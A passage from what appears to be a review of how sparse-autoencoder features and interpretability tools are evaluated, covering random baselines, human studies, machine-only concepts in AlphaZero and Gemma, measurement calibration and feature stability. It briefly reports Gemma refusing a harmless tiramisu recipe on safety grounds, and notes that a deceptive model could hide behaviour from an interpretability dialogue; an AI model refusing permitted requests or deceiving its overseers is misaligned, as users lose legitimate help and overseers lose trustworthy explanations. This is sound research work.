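A low ICC can also arise when features are nearly equal in quality, because even a little noise then changes their ranking. The scores may be accurate enough, but picking the "most interpretable" features from a single run is still unreliable. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the draw and trusting a list of top features only if it overlaps with the list from the next draw at least twice as much as expected by chance. They kept the judge fixed and studied one layer per model, so the full variation may be larger.

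### What random features score

An average of 0.90 is hard to interpret without knowing what a bad tool would score, so Korznikov and colleagues built deliberately handicapped SAEs for comparison. In one version, each feature's decoder direction (the one used to rebuild the activation) started at random, and training could move it only a little. Its cosine similarity with the starting direction, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, had to stay at 0.8 or more. These features scored 0.88 on average, almost as high as the 0.90 for normal training.

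This comparison is less damaging than it looks. A direction of length one that has a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still have a perpendicular component of 0.6, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, so training can still change it substantially. The encoder, which decides when the feature fires, was also free to train. In a stricter version, the researchers fixed the encoder's directions at random and trained only the firing thresholds and the decoder. Only about 30% of these features scored above 0.7. The score can therefore detect a largely random firing pattern, but it can't show that training found the right directions. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not as a verdict on SAEs.

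Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) went further in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* and randomized the language model itself. They trained ordinary SAEs on Pythia models with random weights, which have learned nothing about language. For the largest model (6.9 billion parameters), the fuzzing scores overlapped with those for the trained version. Scores fell to roughly chance only in a control that kept the trained model but gave each word a new random embedding every time it appeared.

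A random network still turns the same word into similar activations each time, which explains much of this result. An SAE can therefore find a feature that fires on "Tuesday", and a language model can describe it well. Most features from the random models responded to one or a few tokens, while those from trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. The descriptions may therefore be correct and the features easy to understand, but the experiment shows that being able to understand a feature doesn't imply that the model learned something interesting.

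The evidence also has limits. Fuzzing was the least reliable of the four methods that van der Ben and colleagues compared, although Heap and colleagues found a similar pattern with detection. The gap between trained and random models was larger in small models. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that automated scores did separate a trained one-layer model from a random one.

If a score cannot distinguish a feature for a word from one for an idea, another measure has to. Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, calculate how strongly each token in the text up to that point influences a feature, and convert these influences into shares p₁, p₂ and so on that add up to 1. Their measure is the entropy

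H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ.

H is 0 if all the influence comes from one token and 3 if eight tokens contribute equally. In pairs of one context-dependent feature and one token-dependent feature, the context-dependent feature had the higher H in 73–84% of cases.

Lin and colleagues then examined features that other researchers had used to make models resist jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules. Most of the effective features had low values and responded to a position in the prompt rather than to harmful intent. Someone who thought they detected harmful intent would probably predict their behavior well on familiar jailbreaks but badly on new ones.

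### Comparing features with concepts people have annotated

Another approach does without written descriptions. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, used photographs in which people had already marked concepts, such as the pattern on a bird's belly or the objects in a street scene. For each concept, a program searched an SAE for up to three features that together matched the annotations best. The match is an F₁ score, which combines precision and sensitivity:

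F₁ = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity).

The coffee feature would get a score of 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.32. Using several features together helps when each covers a different part of the concept. Larger dictionaries match better by chance alone because they offer more features to choose from, so the researchers subtract the score of an untrained SAE when they compare dictionary sizes.

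A feature can match an annotation for the wrong reason. For example, a feature that matches "striped" may be responding to leaves if striped birds tend to sit in front of them. The researchers therefore used an image editor to make pairs of photographs that differ in one concept, such as a bird whose belly changes from solid to striped. They counted how often the features for the new concept switch on and those for the old concept switch off. If the "striped" features switch on in 60% of pairs and the "solid" features switch off in 50%, the score is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 out of a possible 2. Features that switch the wrong way lower the score.

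On both kinds of photograph, untrained SAEs matched the annotations clearly less well than trained ones, and their editing scores were almost zero. One popular measure of whether features respond to a single thing was nearly the same for trained and untrained SAEs, and another measure was higher for the untrained ones. The two new tests also disagreed in some cases. For one SAE design, larger dictionaries matched the bird annotations better but responded worse to the edits, which suggests that some of the extra matches were coincidental.

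This is the most convincing of the automated tests because it doesn't depend on a language model's judgments and it passes the check with untrained SAEs. It is also the hardest to extend. Klotz and colleagues needed detailed annotations and carefully edited images, and changing one concept in a paragraph without changing others may be harder than changing a bird's color in an image. The test also misses clear features whose concepts the annotators didn't think of.

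### What human subjects add

Language models seem to be decent substitutes for people on the narrow task of predicting when a feature fires. In *C²R* (2026), a paper on a new way to train SAEs, three people repeated the task of the judge, GPT-5-mini, on 30 features and made 450 predictions each. Its predictions matched theirs 97.3% of the time, and the feature scores from people and the model had a correlation of 0.74.

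People with expert knowledge can do the task too. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) describes a test in which five medical experts read descriptions of features from a medical search model and judged whether each feature would fire on a given passage. Their averaged answers were correct for 27 of 30 passages. In the other three cases, the feature fired when the averaged answer was that it would not. The features came from the 60 with the highest automated scores, so the result shows what experts can do with the best descriptions. Averaging also removes individual errors, so a single doctor may be less accurate.

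Human judgments also contain errors, which matter most when a concept is rare. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* that online workers made mistakes about 13% of the time even with clear concepts such as "lizard". Suppose 100 out of 10,000 images show a lizard. A worker with this error rate would correctly mark 87 of them but also mark 1,287 images without a lizard, so only 6% of the marked images would contain one. Having three workers check a single description against a whole set of images would cost about $600. Oikarinen and colleagues cut the cost of such studies by a factor of about 150 by choosing the most informative images and combining the workers' answers statistically.

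The best reason to involve people is to learn things that prediction scores don't measure. Nicolson (2024), in *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging*, studied sonographers who estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images with help from a model that explained its estimates. Explanations that did not match how the sonographers reached a decision could lower both their trust and their performance. Some participants found the explanations helpful and others did not. A language model that predicts activations can't reveal these effects, because it has no working habits that an explanation could disrupt.

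Human studies also show how much effort it takes to understand a feature. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), participants looked at five images for each of two features, one for leafless branches and one for bodies of water, and worked out what made each feature fire. They then predicted how strongly it would fire in different parts of ten more images. The task took 25 minutes on average, even though the researchers had simplified the strengths to low, medium and high.

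### How many features a person can follow

One of the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B has 73,728 features. At 12.5 minutes per feature, one person would need 15,360 hours, or more than seven years of full-time work, to go through them all. Reading finished descriptions is faster, but the number of features is still a problem. In those SAEs, between 80 and 320 features are active on a typical token, depending on the settings. Even for the narrow grammar task that Arora and colleagues studied, an explanation needed about 200 neurons after they removed everything unnecessary.

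Small errors in the descriptions also add up. Suppose each description has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others. If a conclusion depends on three features, the chance that all three descriptions are right is 0.95³, or 86%. With 20 features, it drops to 36%. With 200, the reader should expect ten wrong descriptions and has no way of knowing which ones. An explanation that uses a thousand features can be impossible to follow or check, even if each feature is clear.

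Showing only the most important features makes an explanation easier to read, but the choice of features can affect what a user concludes. A user who sees five features needs to know how much of the model's behaviour they account for, and whether seeing the hidden ones would change the conclusion.

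## Concepts that a model uses and people lack

A feature can also be hard to understand because people have no concept for what it represents. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and its 37th move in the second game surprised both Lee and the commentators. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) suggests that the move may have come from a general pattern on the board that human players had not thought of. A tool that described AlphaGo's features in existing Go vocabulary could not have described such a pattern accurately.

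### Learnable concepts and alien concepts

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the problem with sets. C_M contains the concepts available to a machine, and C_H those that a person understands. If C_M lies entirely inside C_H, the person already has every concept needed to follow the machine's computation. Otherwise there is a remainder:

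C_M \ C_H = the concepts in C_M that are not in C_H.

People could learn some of these concepts with effort and a good explanation. The others, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts (C_A), affect what the machine does, but nobody can translate them into human terms.

If a model relies heavily on alien concepts, interpretability cannot succeed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the opposite hope explanatory optimism. Its strong form holds that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of any intelligence in a suitable class, and its weak form holds that they can understand most of it. The idea resembles the principle in computer science that any universal computer can simulate any other. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't define the class or argue that either form is true. The strong form also allows people as much time as they need, along with memory aids and other tools, so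 a concept might count as learnable even if a safety auditor could not grasp it in a week.

### The argument against insisting on comprehensible units

These ideas lead to an argument against the demand for comprehensibility:

- Models may compute with concepts outside human vocabulary.
- A tool limited to that vocabulary will miss these concepts or distort them.
- Insisting on comprehensible units can therefore hide what matters.

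Language models learn from human text, which is one reason to doubt that they use many concepts people lack. To predict the next word, a model has to track distinctions that human writers made, and this should favour shared concepts. Some people expect the remaining gap between human and model concepts to disappear as models grow. Hewitt and colleagues reply that the gap may have narrowed while models were approaching human ability, but superhuman models will probably widen it. They also point out that changing one apparently meaningless word in a prompt can drastically change a model's response, and nobody knows how to reason about why.

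AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that many human chess concepts could be predicted accurately from its activations. These concepts seem to be useful in the game itself, so a model can share them with people without learning from human text. However, the result doesn't show how many of the model's concepts people lack, because a probe for a human concept can only find human concepts.

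It is also unclear whether human vocabulary is too limited. A long description in existing words might convey any concept. Hewitt and colleagues accept this possibility but object that such descriptions would be cumbersome, like having to describe a house every time instead of saying "house". That is a reason to want new words, but it doesn't show that a tool without them must miss anything.

The risk that labels distort is more convincing. OpenAI researchers found a single unit whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". The name encourages people to assume that the unit agrees with human judgements of sentiment even where nobody has checked. But removing the labels would not make a tool neutral. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi note, an SAE assumes that features are sparse and lie along directions, so it can miss a concept that the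 model stores differently, even one that people would understand easily.

Some tools make it easier than others to notice missing concepts. When an SAE leaves something out of its reconstruction, the user can measure the error and see that the reconstruction is incomplete. Measuring this error doesn't expose a misleading label, because renaming a feature doesn't change the reconstruction. The argument is therefore strongest against tools that label unfamiliar concepts with familiar words.

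### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tested whether people can learn anything from C_M \ C_H. They looked for concepts in four steps:

1. They compared two versions of AlphaZero that differed by 75 points on chess's Elo rating scale, and kept positions where the two preferred different moves. This favoured concepts that AlphaZero had learned late in training.
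2. AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations. For each position, the researchers took the continuation it chose and some that it rejected. They then looked for a direction v, with few non-zero weights, on which the chosen continuation scored higher at every step t: v · z⁺ₜ > v · z⁻ₜ. Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations for the chosen and rejected continuations. They reversed the inequality for plans that work by avoiding something.
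3. They collected other positions that satisfied the same inequalities, trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on some of them and tested it on the rest. This student had to start out agreeing with the final version on fewer than 20% of the best moves. The step removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.
4. They checked whether they could rebuild each remaining direction more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from human games, using the network's activations for both. This removed another 27.1%.

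Out of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would survive both filters. Many candidates were already known or fitted only one position, so those filtered out were not necessarily incomprehensible to people. But the selection favoured concepts that can be taught by example, so we can't use the study to estimate what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn. The test for novelty is also indirect, because players may understand an idea that rarely appears in their games.

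Four grandmasters took part, all current or former world champions. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept, then studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge* (Schut, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes this work, treats translation into a form people can understand as the last stage of extracting knowledge from a model. In this study, the translation consisted entirely of examples, and nobody named or described the concepts.

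| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a good central square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour takes an extra move, but the advanced pawn weakens the black king enough for White to give up the queen a few moves later and still come out ahead. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice loses. The grandmaster who worked on this concept solved none of its four puzzles at first and two of four afterwards. The researchers also described the concept in words, but warned that their description might not capture it fully.

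Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. This error looks too small, because the usual formula gives at least 0.3 for any results with these counts and a net gain of 11 puzzles. The average gain is still more than two standard errors above zero.

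A bigger problem is that no comparison group of grandmasters studied random positions from AlphaZero's games. The researchers did make this comparison for the AI student, which learned faster from positions chosen for a concept. The human players may have learned the concepts, or they may only have learned to look for stranger moves, since an answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and call the study a proof of concept. The study makes it plausible that some of AlphaZero's knowledge is new to the best players and that they can learn it, but an average club player might get nothing from the same puzzles.

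### New words for machine concepts

Chess players can learn from puzzles, but most subjects have no equally convenient format. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose coining new words for machine concepts. A new word signals that the machine's concept may differ from the closest human one, and people can combine it with ordinary language, as in "a good_M answer, but shorter".

The researchers create such a word by adding one entry to a model's vocabulary and training only its embedding. The training data consists of prompts that contain the word, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. For "good_M", Google's Gemma model scored several of its own answers to each question, and the researchers used the highest-scoring answer as the preferred one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. After training, Gemma gave its answers an average score of 3.8 out of 5 when asked for "extremely good_M"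 answers and 3.2 when asked for "extremely not good_M" ones, although the training had never included "not". When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely not good_M, Gemma refused on safety grounds, which is consistent with the low scores it often gave its own refusals.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, went on to ask a model what its new words meant. They trained seven words for a small version of Gemma, using 2,100 examples for each. The concepts included flattery, wrong answers and answers of a single sentence. To measure a word's effect, they calculated how far it moved the model from its usual behaviour towards the training examples:

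share of the gap closed = (result − usual behaviour) / (training examples − usual behaviour).

The new words closed 92% of the gap on average. The researchers then questioned Gemma about each word, had a stronger model condense the answers into an instruction, and used that instruction in place of the word. These instructions closed 83%, even though Gemma's training had included no descriptions of the words. Single-word synonyms did much worse, and the most common one closed 25%.

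Gemma's strangest synonym for the word that produces single-sentence answers was "lack". Gemma's answers normally averaged 42.9 sentences, while the training examples averaged 1.2. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", Gemma's average fell to 15.8, which is 65% of the way to the training examples' average. The same request reduced the median answer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym. It is good evidence of distortion because it shortens both models' answers but would mislead almost any human reader.

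The longer descriptions can mislead too. The one for wrong answers closed 127% of the gap, meaning that it produced worse answers than those in the training examples. It included instructions to reply with a randomly chosen word or a random string of characters. Such replies are wrong, but a person who read the description would expect gibberish rather than mistakes. The test can show that a description causes the right behaviour without showing that it has the right meaning.

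People already had these seven concepts, too. A better candidate for a machine concept was "likely", a word for answers that are more probable under Gemini than a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the trained word, but only 28% of the time when given five examples instead. The experiment taught this concept to a model, and a person would still have to learn it.

### Using the model as a teacher

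The grandmasters could not ask AlphaZero why it had rejected their moves. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes a conversation in which the model helps the user understand it. The conversation must run over several turns, and the model must take the initiative in explaining and keep track of what the user knows and misunderstands. Afterwards, the user should be better able to predict what the model will do.

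Kim and colleagues borrow psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people learn most from tasks slightly beyond what they can do alone. In their hypothetical example, a chess tutor could detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow positional play. It could then introduce a new word for a superhuman concept and build up to it with puzzles and questions. They report no experiment. Been Kim also co-wrote the AlphaZero study and both papers on new words, so evidence from researchers outside this group would be useful.

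The proposal depends on a cooperative model. Kim and colleagues accept that a deceptive model could leave out important behaviour, and they consider direct inspection of the internals more suitable for high-stakes safety work. They also suggest combining the two by questioning a model while researchers change its internals, so that a false explanation would have to stay consistent with what the changes reveal. Even an honest tutor could distort an unfamiliar concept by adapting so closely to what its user already knew that it substituted a familiar one.

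Such conversations are hard to evaluate because the user's replies are part of the method. Two users will have different conversations, so researchers can't easily repeat an experiment or isolate what helped. Kim and colleagues suggest having language models stand in for some users, but still want to measure results on real tasks, such as whether people debug a model faster.

### Detecting that a concept is missing

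People have to notice that a concept is missing before anyone can teach it. To find missing concepts, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, look for contradictions among the concepts people already have. For example, a traveller might know only two concepts, the distances to the North and South Poles. On the Earth's surface, one distance grows as the other shrinks. But if the traveller goes underground and measures both distances along a smaller sphere at that depth, both shrink. The contradiction disappears once the traveller has the concept of depth.

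To find such cases in a model, the researchers compare the directions for two known concepts with each feature of an SAE. Let s(a, b) be the similarity of two directions, from −1 to 1. Feature j "frustrates" concepts 1 and 2 if

sign of s(1, 2) ≠ sign of [s(1, j) × s(2, j)].

Suppose the two distances have a similarity of −0.5 with each other, and similarities of −0.6 and −0.7 with depth. The product of the two similarities with depth is +0.42, which has the opposite sign to −0.5, so the strength of the frustration is 0.42. For each pair of concepts, the researchers report the strongest frustration they find among all the features.

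Ordinary similarity between directions didn't reveal these contradictions reliably. Parisini and colleagues therefore weight directions by their effect on a task. They train a small classifier on the same activations and calculate

F = average of p(1 − p) g gᵀ

s(a, b) = aᵀFb / √(aᵀFa × bᵀFb),

where p is the classifier's predicted probability and g lists how strongly its score responds to each entry of the activation. The average covers inputs on which the classifier is unsure. A purely linear classifier could never reveal a contradiction, because g would be the same for every input and all similarities would be consistent values of 1 or −1. The measure therefore depends on how the classifier's sensitivity changes between inputs.

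In 600 artificial datasets, models that had to base their predictions on known concepts were less accurate when hidden concepts contradicted the known ones (frustration) than when they reinforced them. Unrestricted classifiers did about equally well in both cases. This supports the worry that insisting on familiar concepts can lose important information.

The researchers also tried two real tasks. One was detecting sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines, with positive and negative sentiment as the known concepts and emotional intensity as the missing one. The other was telling gulls from terns in photographs, with wing pattern as the missing concept. On both tasks, adding the missing concept reduced frustration between the two known ones. The evidence is weak because the p-value was 0.049 and came from ten training runs that shared most of their data.

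People already understood intensity and wing pattern, and the researchers had left them out on purpose. The method can therefore warn users that their list of concepts is incomplete and point to an SAE feature that conflicts with it. Users would still have to find out what the feature means and whether they can learn it.

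## What turns a reading into a measurement

The coffee score of 2.46 in the example with three numbers means little by itself. To compare it with another feature's score, a user needs a common unit. To interpret a rise to 2.60, the user also needs to know how much the score varies when nothing relevant has changed. Users need this information to adjust the tool too, because without it they can't tell whether a new setting changed the reading or they are seeing normal variation.

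### The thermometer

In *What Makes A Good Measurement Device?*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth asks what an interpretability tool would need to resemble a thermometer. A thermometer gives a single number that means the same to everyone and predicts what will happen in many settings. For example, if two objects touch, the one that reads hotter cools and the other warms up.

Wentworth uses the comparison to criticize a popular plan to train a second network to imitate people's written explanations of what parts of a network do. This would be like training a network to imitate people's reports of how hot things feel to the touch. Such a network would be convenient but much less useful to science than a thermometer. Wentworth thinks most of the value comes from noticing a pattern so regular that one number can predict it.

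The commenter Davidmanheim objected that people can measure weight and temperature because they understand the laws behind them. Nobody, he argued, has such laws for alignment, meaning how well an AI system's goals match what people want. Wentworth answered that alignment may not be the right thing to measure, because researchers have to discover, not choose, which quantities are natural. Another commenter pointed out that perceived temperature exists only in people's heads, so asking people may be the best way to measure it. A further reply was that nobody knows exactly what people's reports measure, so it is hard to say how they would extend to new cases, such as unfamiliar kinds of deception.

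Interpretability tools deal with facts about the network, such as how strongly a neuron responds to a piece of code, and with properties that depend partly on human judgement, such as whether a comment is toxic. A more precise reading of the activations won't settle a disagreement about toxicity.

*On inventing temperature and the realness of properties* describes another problem with the first thermometers: nobody had an existing thermometer to check them against. Researchers who read activations have the same problem. They can't look up the correct score, so they have to test whether a reading repeats, whether it is right in cases with a known answer, and whether it predicts anything else.

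### Calibrated concept profiles

*Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) attempts this for the simplest kind of reading, the activity of single neurons. The model is OpenCoder-1.5B, a small language model for programming, and the concepts are Python constructs such as the `for` loop, which repeats a piece of code.

A neuron's response to a loop varies with the variable names, the length of the prompt and the surrounding code. Its response to loops in general is therefore an average over a population of prompts that the researcher has chosen. If these are a few handwritten examples, the average also reflects whatever else they have in common. If they are passages of real code, nobody can say exactly what the population is. Wilam instead lists the factors that vary, measures how often each value occurs in 253,398 public Python files, and has a program generate prompts at those rates. There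 are three sets:

- Set A contains the construct in its proper role, such as real `for` loops.
- Set B contains the same word in other roles, such as "for" in a comment or in a piece of quoted text.
- Set C is ordinary code, which the program generates without regard to any construct.

Subtracting the average for set B from the average for set A removes the response to the word itself. Set C provides the unit. For each neuron and each kind of position in a prompt, Wilam calculates the average activity μ₀ and the spread σ₀ on set C, then converts every activity x in the other two sets to

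z = (x − μ₀) / σ₀.

The neuron's entry in the profile is its average z on set A minus its average z on set B. Suppose that a neuron's mean response is 1.8 to loops and 0.8 to the word alone, and that its ordinary spread is 0.5. Its entry is

(1.8 − 0.8) / 0.5 = 2.

The ordinary level μ₀ cancels out as long as both sets are read at the same kinds of position. A neuron with a spread of 10 would get an entry of only 0.1 for the same difference, because the difference is small compared with the neuron's usual variation. The complete profile has 147,456 entries, one for each neuron.

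To measure the noise, Wilam draws sets A and B a second time, keeping the basic shapes of the code but changing the names and surroundings. This gives a second profile. If we scale both profiles to length one, the distance between them is

d = √(2(1 − cos)),

where cos is their cosine similarity. Two draws with a similarity of 0.98 differ by √0.04 = 0.2, and this becomes the noise unit. If the profile then moves by 0.6 as the model trains, it has changed by 3 units. A move of 0.1 would be half a unit, too small to mean anything.

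Wilam runs nine checks before reading a profile. The model has to pass the first two in the table, which test for profiles that arise from the arithmetic or the sampling alone. The other seven limit how researchers may use the profile.

| Question | Result on OpenCoder-1.5B |
|---|---|
| Does a profile remain after shuffling which prompts belong to A and B? | The real profile was typically 10.7 times as large as the 95th percentile of the shuffled ones |
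| Do two halves of the same set give a profile? | The real profile was typically 12.8 times as large as the 95th percentile of these |
| Do the two draws agree? | Median similarity of 0.986 |
| How many prompts does a stable profile need? | Typically 56 of the 720 |
| Does prompt length matter? | It affected a median of 2.4% of a construct's neurons, but 55% for `with` and 49% for `for` |
| Does the mixture of prompts matter? | Changing it moved the profile by a median of 2.34 noise units |
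| Are the error margins wide enough? | Typically yes, but they were too narrow for 33 constructs |
| Do A and B have the same other constructs nearby? | No, for all eight constructs to which the question applies |
| Does the minimum allowed spread matter? | By at most 0.035 noise units |

The most important restriction is that the profile depends on the mixture of prompts. Two laboratories that used different proportions of short and long prompts, or of different variable names, could get clearly different profiles, and each would be right about its own population. Correcting for differences in nearby code also moved the profile, by 2.95 units for `for` and 5.50 for `with`.

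Wilam generated prompts for 188 constructs and read 169. The other 19 had no consistent token to read because of how OpenCoder splits text into tokens. The 5% of neurons with the largest entries count as a construct's carriers. The word "for" shares about 25% of its carriers between loops and comprehensions, which are a compact way of building a list. That figure can be judged against the 5% that two random sets would share and the 87% that two draws of the loop prompts share. The model therefore represents the two roles as related but largely different.

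The carriers also affect predictions. Wilam set them to zero for the 16 constructs where Python's grammar determines what comes next. For 14 of these, the model's prediction loss rose more than it did on average for random sets of the same size. The median difference was 0.40, which means the correct token's probability fell by about a third.

The profile's resolution, the smallest change it can detect, matters when researchers follow a model through training. Between versions of OpenCoder saved 1,000 training steps apart, the profile moved by a median of 8.56 noise units early in training and 3.56 later. Almost every construct moved by more than one unit between neighbouring versions, so the method can date changes to within 1,000 steps. By contrast, linear probes distinguished set A from set B with a median accuracy of 99.8% in the first saved version and 99.9% at the end of training, which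 left almost no room for their accuracy to reflect changes during training.

Dividing a neuron's response by its ordinary spread can make a weakening response look stronger. If the response falls from 1.0 to 0.8 during training while the spread falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the standardized response rises from 2 to 4. The profile grew in standardized units for 144 of the 169 constructs but shrank in raw units for 148. Wilam therefore uses raw units to measure the size of a response and standardized units to identify the neurons. The noise unit is also too small for calculating error margins, because both draws use the same eight basic shapes of code for each construct. Wilam calculates the margins by resampling those shapes instead.

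OpenCoder's training data isn't public, so nobody knows how closely public Python files resemble it. Half of the prompts have 55 tokens or fewer, and Wilam didn't compare the prompts with real code. Wilam didn't read the residual stream or test a second model either. Users must also name the concept in advance. This is easy for Python, because a program can decide whether a given "for" begins a loop. For deception, someone would have to decide which tokens to read and what the same words without the deception would look like, and those choices could easily affect the measurement more than the noise does.

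### Testing a tool on known cases

A broken tool can return a plausible number. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes six ways this happened during research on how models refuse requests. In one case, the tool measured how much a direction overlaps with a group of directions for moral content in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model. A low score for the refusal direction would suggest that refusal has little to do with morality.

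At the token where the model decides whether to refuse, however, known moral directions scored only 0.40 to 0.47 when tested against the others, while five per cent of random directions scored above 0.557. Since the known cases didn't stand out from random ones, a low score for refusal at that token would be uninformative.

The reason is that activations there vary along few directions, so unrelated directions overlap a lot. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the different directions, their effective number is

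(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

The effective number is 10 for ten equal variances and about 1 when one variance dominates. It was 14.7 for OLMo, although OLMo's activations have thousands of entries. In Qwen2.5-7B, the problem occurred elsewhere in the text, where a single entry accounted for 59% of the variance and the effective number was 1. Dividing each entry by its own spread, much as Wilam does for neurons, raised the effective number to 39.

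All six failures come from one research programme, and Reblitz-Richardson established each in only one or two of four models, so we don't know how common they are elsewhere. But testing a tool on a known case takes little effort, and a score of zero is hard to interpret without such a test.

### Whether an SAE finds the same features again

Reading the same neuron twice is easy because the neuron is a fixed part of the model. An SAE's features are created during training, which starts from random numbers. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs that differed only in the seed, the setting that determines these numbers. They matched the features of the two SAEs once by encoder and once by decoder, and counted a pair as shared if both matchings contained it with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. This threshold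 is fairly lenient, since 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees.

For Pythia-160M, a small model, the two SAEs shared 42% of their roughly 33,000 features. For Llama 3 8B, they shared 30% of about 131,000. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no match in the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap, and larger dictionaries reduced it. SAEs with the older sparsity penalty were more stable than those with TopK.

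Features that don't recur across training runs can still be easy to understand. One such feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 in the automated detection test. So a good description doesn't show that another training run would find the same feature, and a single run misses many comprehensible features.

For *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and looked for each feature of one SAE in the other 95. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of them. The higher figure may reflect the different model, the smaller dictionary and a matching rule that compared only decoder directions. The average combines many features that recurred in nearly every run with a smaller group that recurred in almost none.

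Removing the stable features damaged the SAE's reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features more often responded to spelling or punctuation, and 39% of their descriptions mentioned parts of words, compared with 11% for stable features.

The individual directions of the unstable features differed between runs. Together, however, these features covered much the same region of activation space each time, so they were not just noise. In such cases, researchers have better grounds for a claim about the whole region than about one feature in it.

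Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that even a stable dictionary doesn't guarantee stable readings. Suppose a dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and up to two features may be active. The activation (0.6, 0.8) can then be encoded as either the third feature at strength 1, or the first at 0.6 and the second at 0.8. Both reconstruct the activation perfectly, but a user would read different concepts from them.

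To measure this, Nelson and colleagues matched the features of two SAEs and compared which ones were active on the same text:

overlap = features active in both / features active in at least one.

For standard TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, the overlap was 0.40, meaning that only about 23 of each SAE's 40 active features per token matched. Allowing features to have negative strengths raised the overlap to 0.63, or about 31 of 40, but made the reconstruction slightly worse. A more elaborate encoder gave nearly perfect agreement on one kind of artificial data. That result did not carry over to Pythia, where the encoder had the best reconstruction but an overlap of only 0.38, lower than the standard design's.

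Reconstruction quality is also a poor guide to whether an SAE has seen enough data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs for Gemma-2-2B that had trained on different numbers of activations with one that had trained on 500 million. Using the same strict rule as Paulo and Belrose, they found these shares of matching features:

| Training activations | ReLU SAE | BatchTopK SAE |
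|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28% | 2% |
| 25 million | 41% | 17% |
| 50 million | 47% | 29% |

BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that sets the number of active features for a whole batch of inputs. Both designs needed far less data to come close to the reference SAE in reconstruction than to get matching features. A looser rule, which required only that a feature's encoder and decoder have the same partner, matched 67% of BatchTopK features after 5 million activations. But such partners can be very different. In a ReLU example, a feature for medical terms was paired with one that responded to mathematical expressions and code.

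These figures may overstate how well features would recur with a different seed. In two of the three pairs that Ghosh and colleagues show, the features have the same position in both dictionaries. This would be very unlikely unless both SAEs had started from the same random numbers.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, recommends running a method with several seeds and reporting both the findings that recur and those that don't. Each seed requires its own training run, but anyone who claims to have listed a model's concepts needs to compare results across seeds.

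### Whether the benchmarks are reliable

Researchers choose between SAE designs with the help of benchmarks, which are measuring tools themselves. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six tests from SAEBench, the standard collection. One check was to score the same SAE five times with different seeds. If the scores have a standard deviation s, two single scores must differ by about

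2.78 × √2 × s = 3.93s

before the difference is reliable at the usual 95% level. The √2 appears because both scores are noisy, and 2.78 is the statistical multiplier for an estimate based on five runs.

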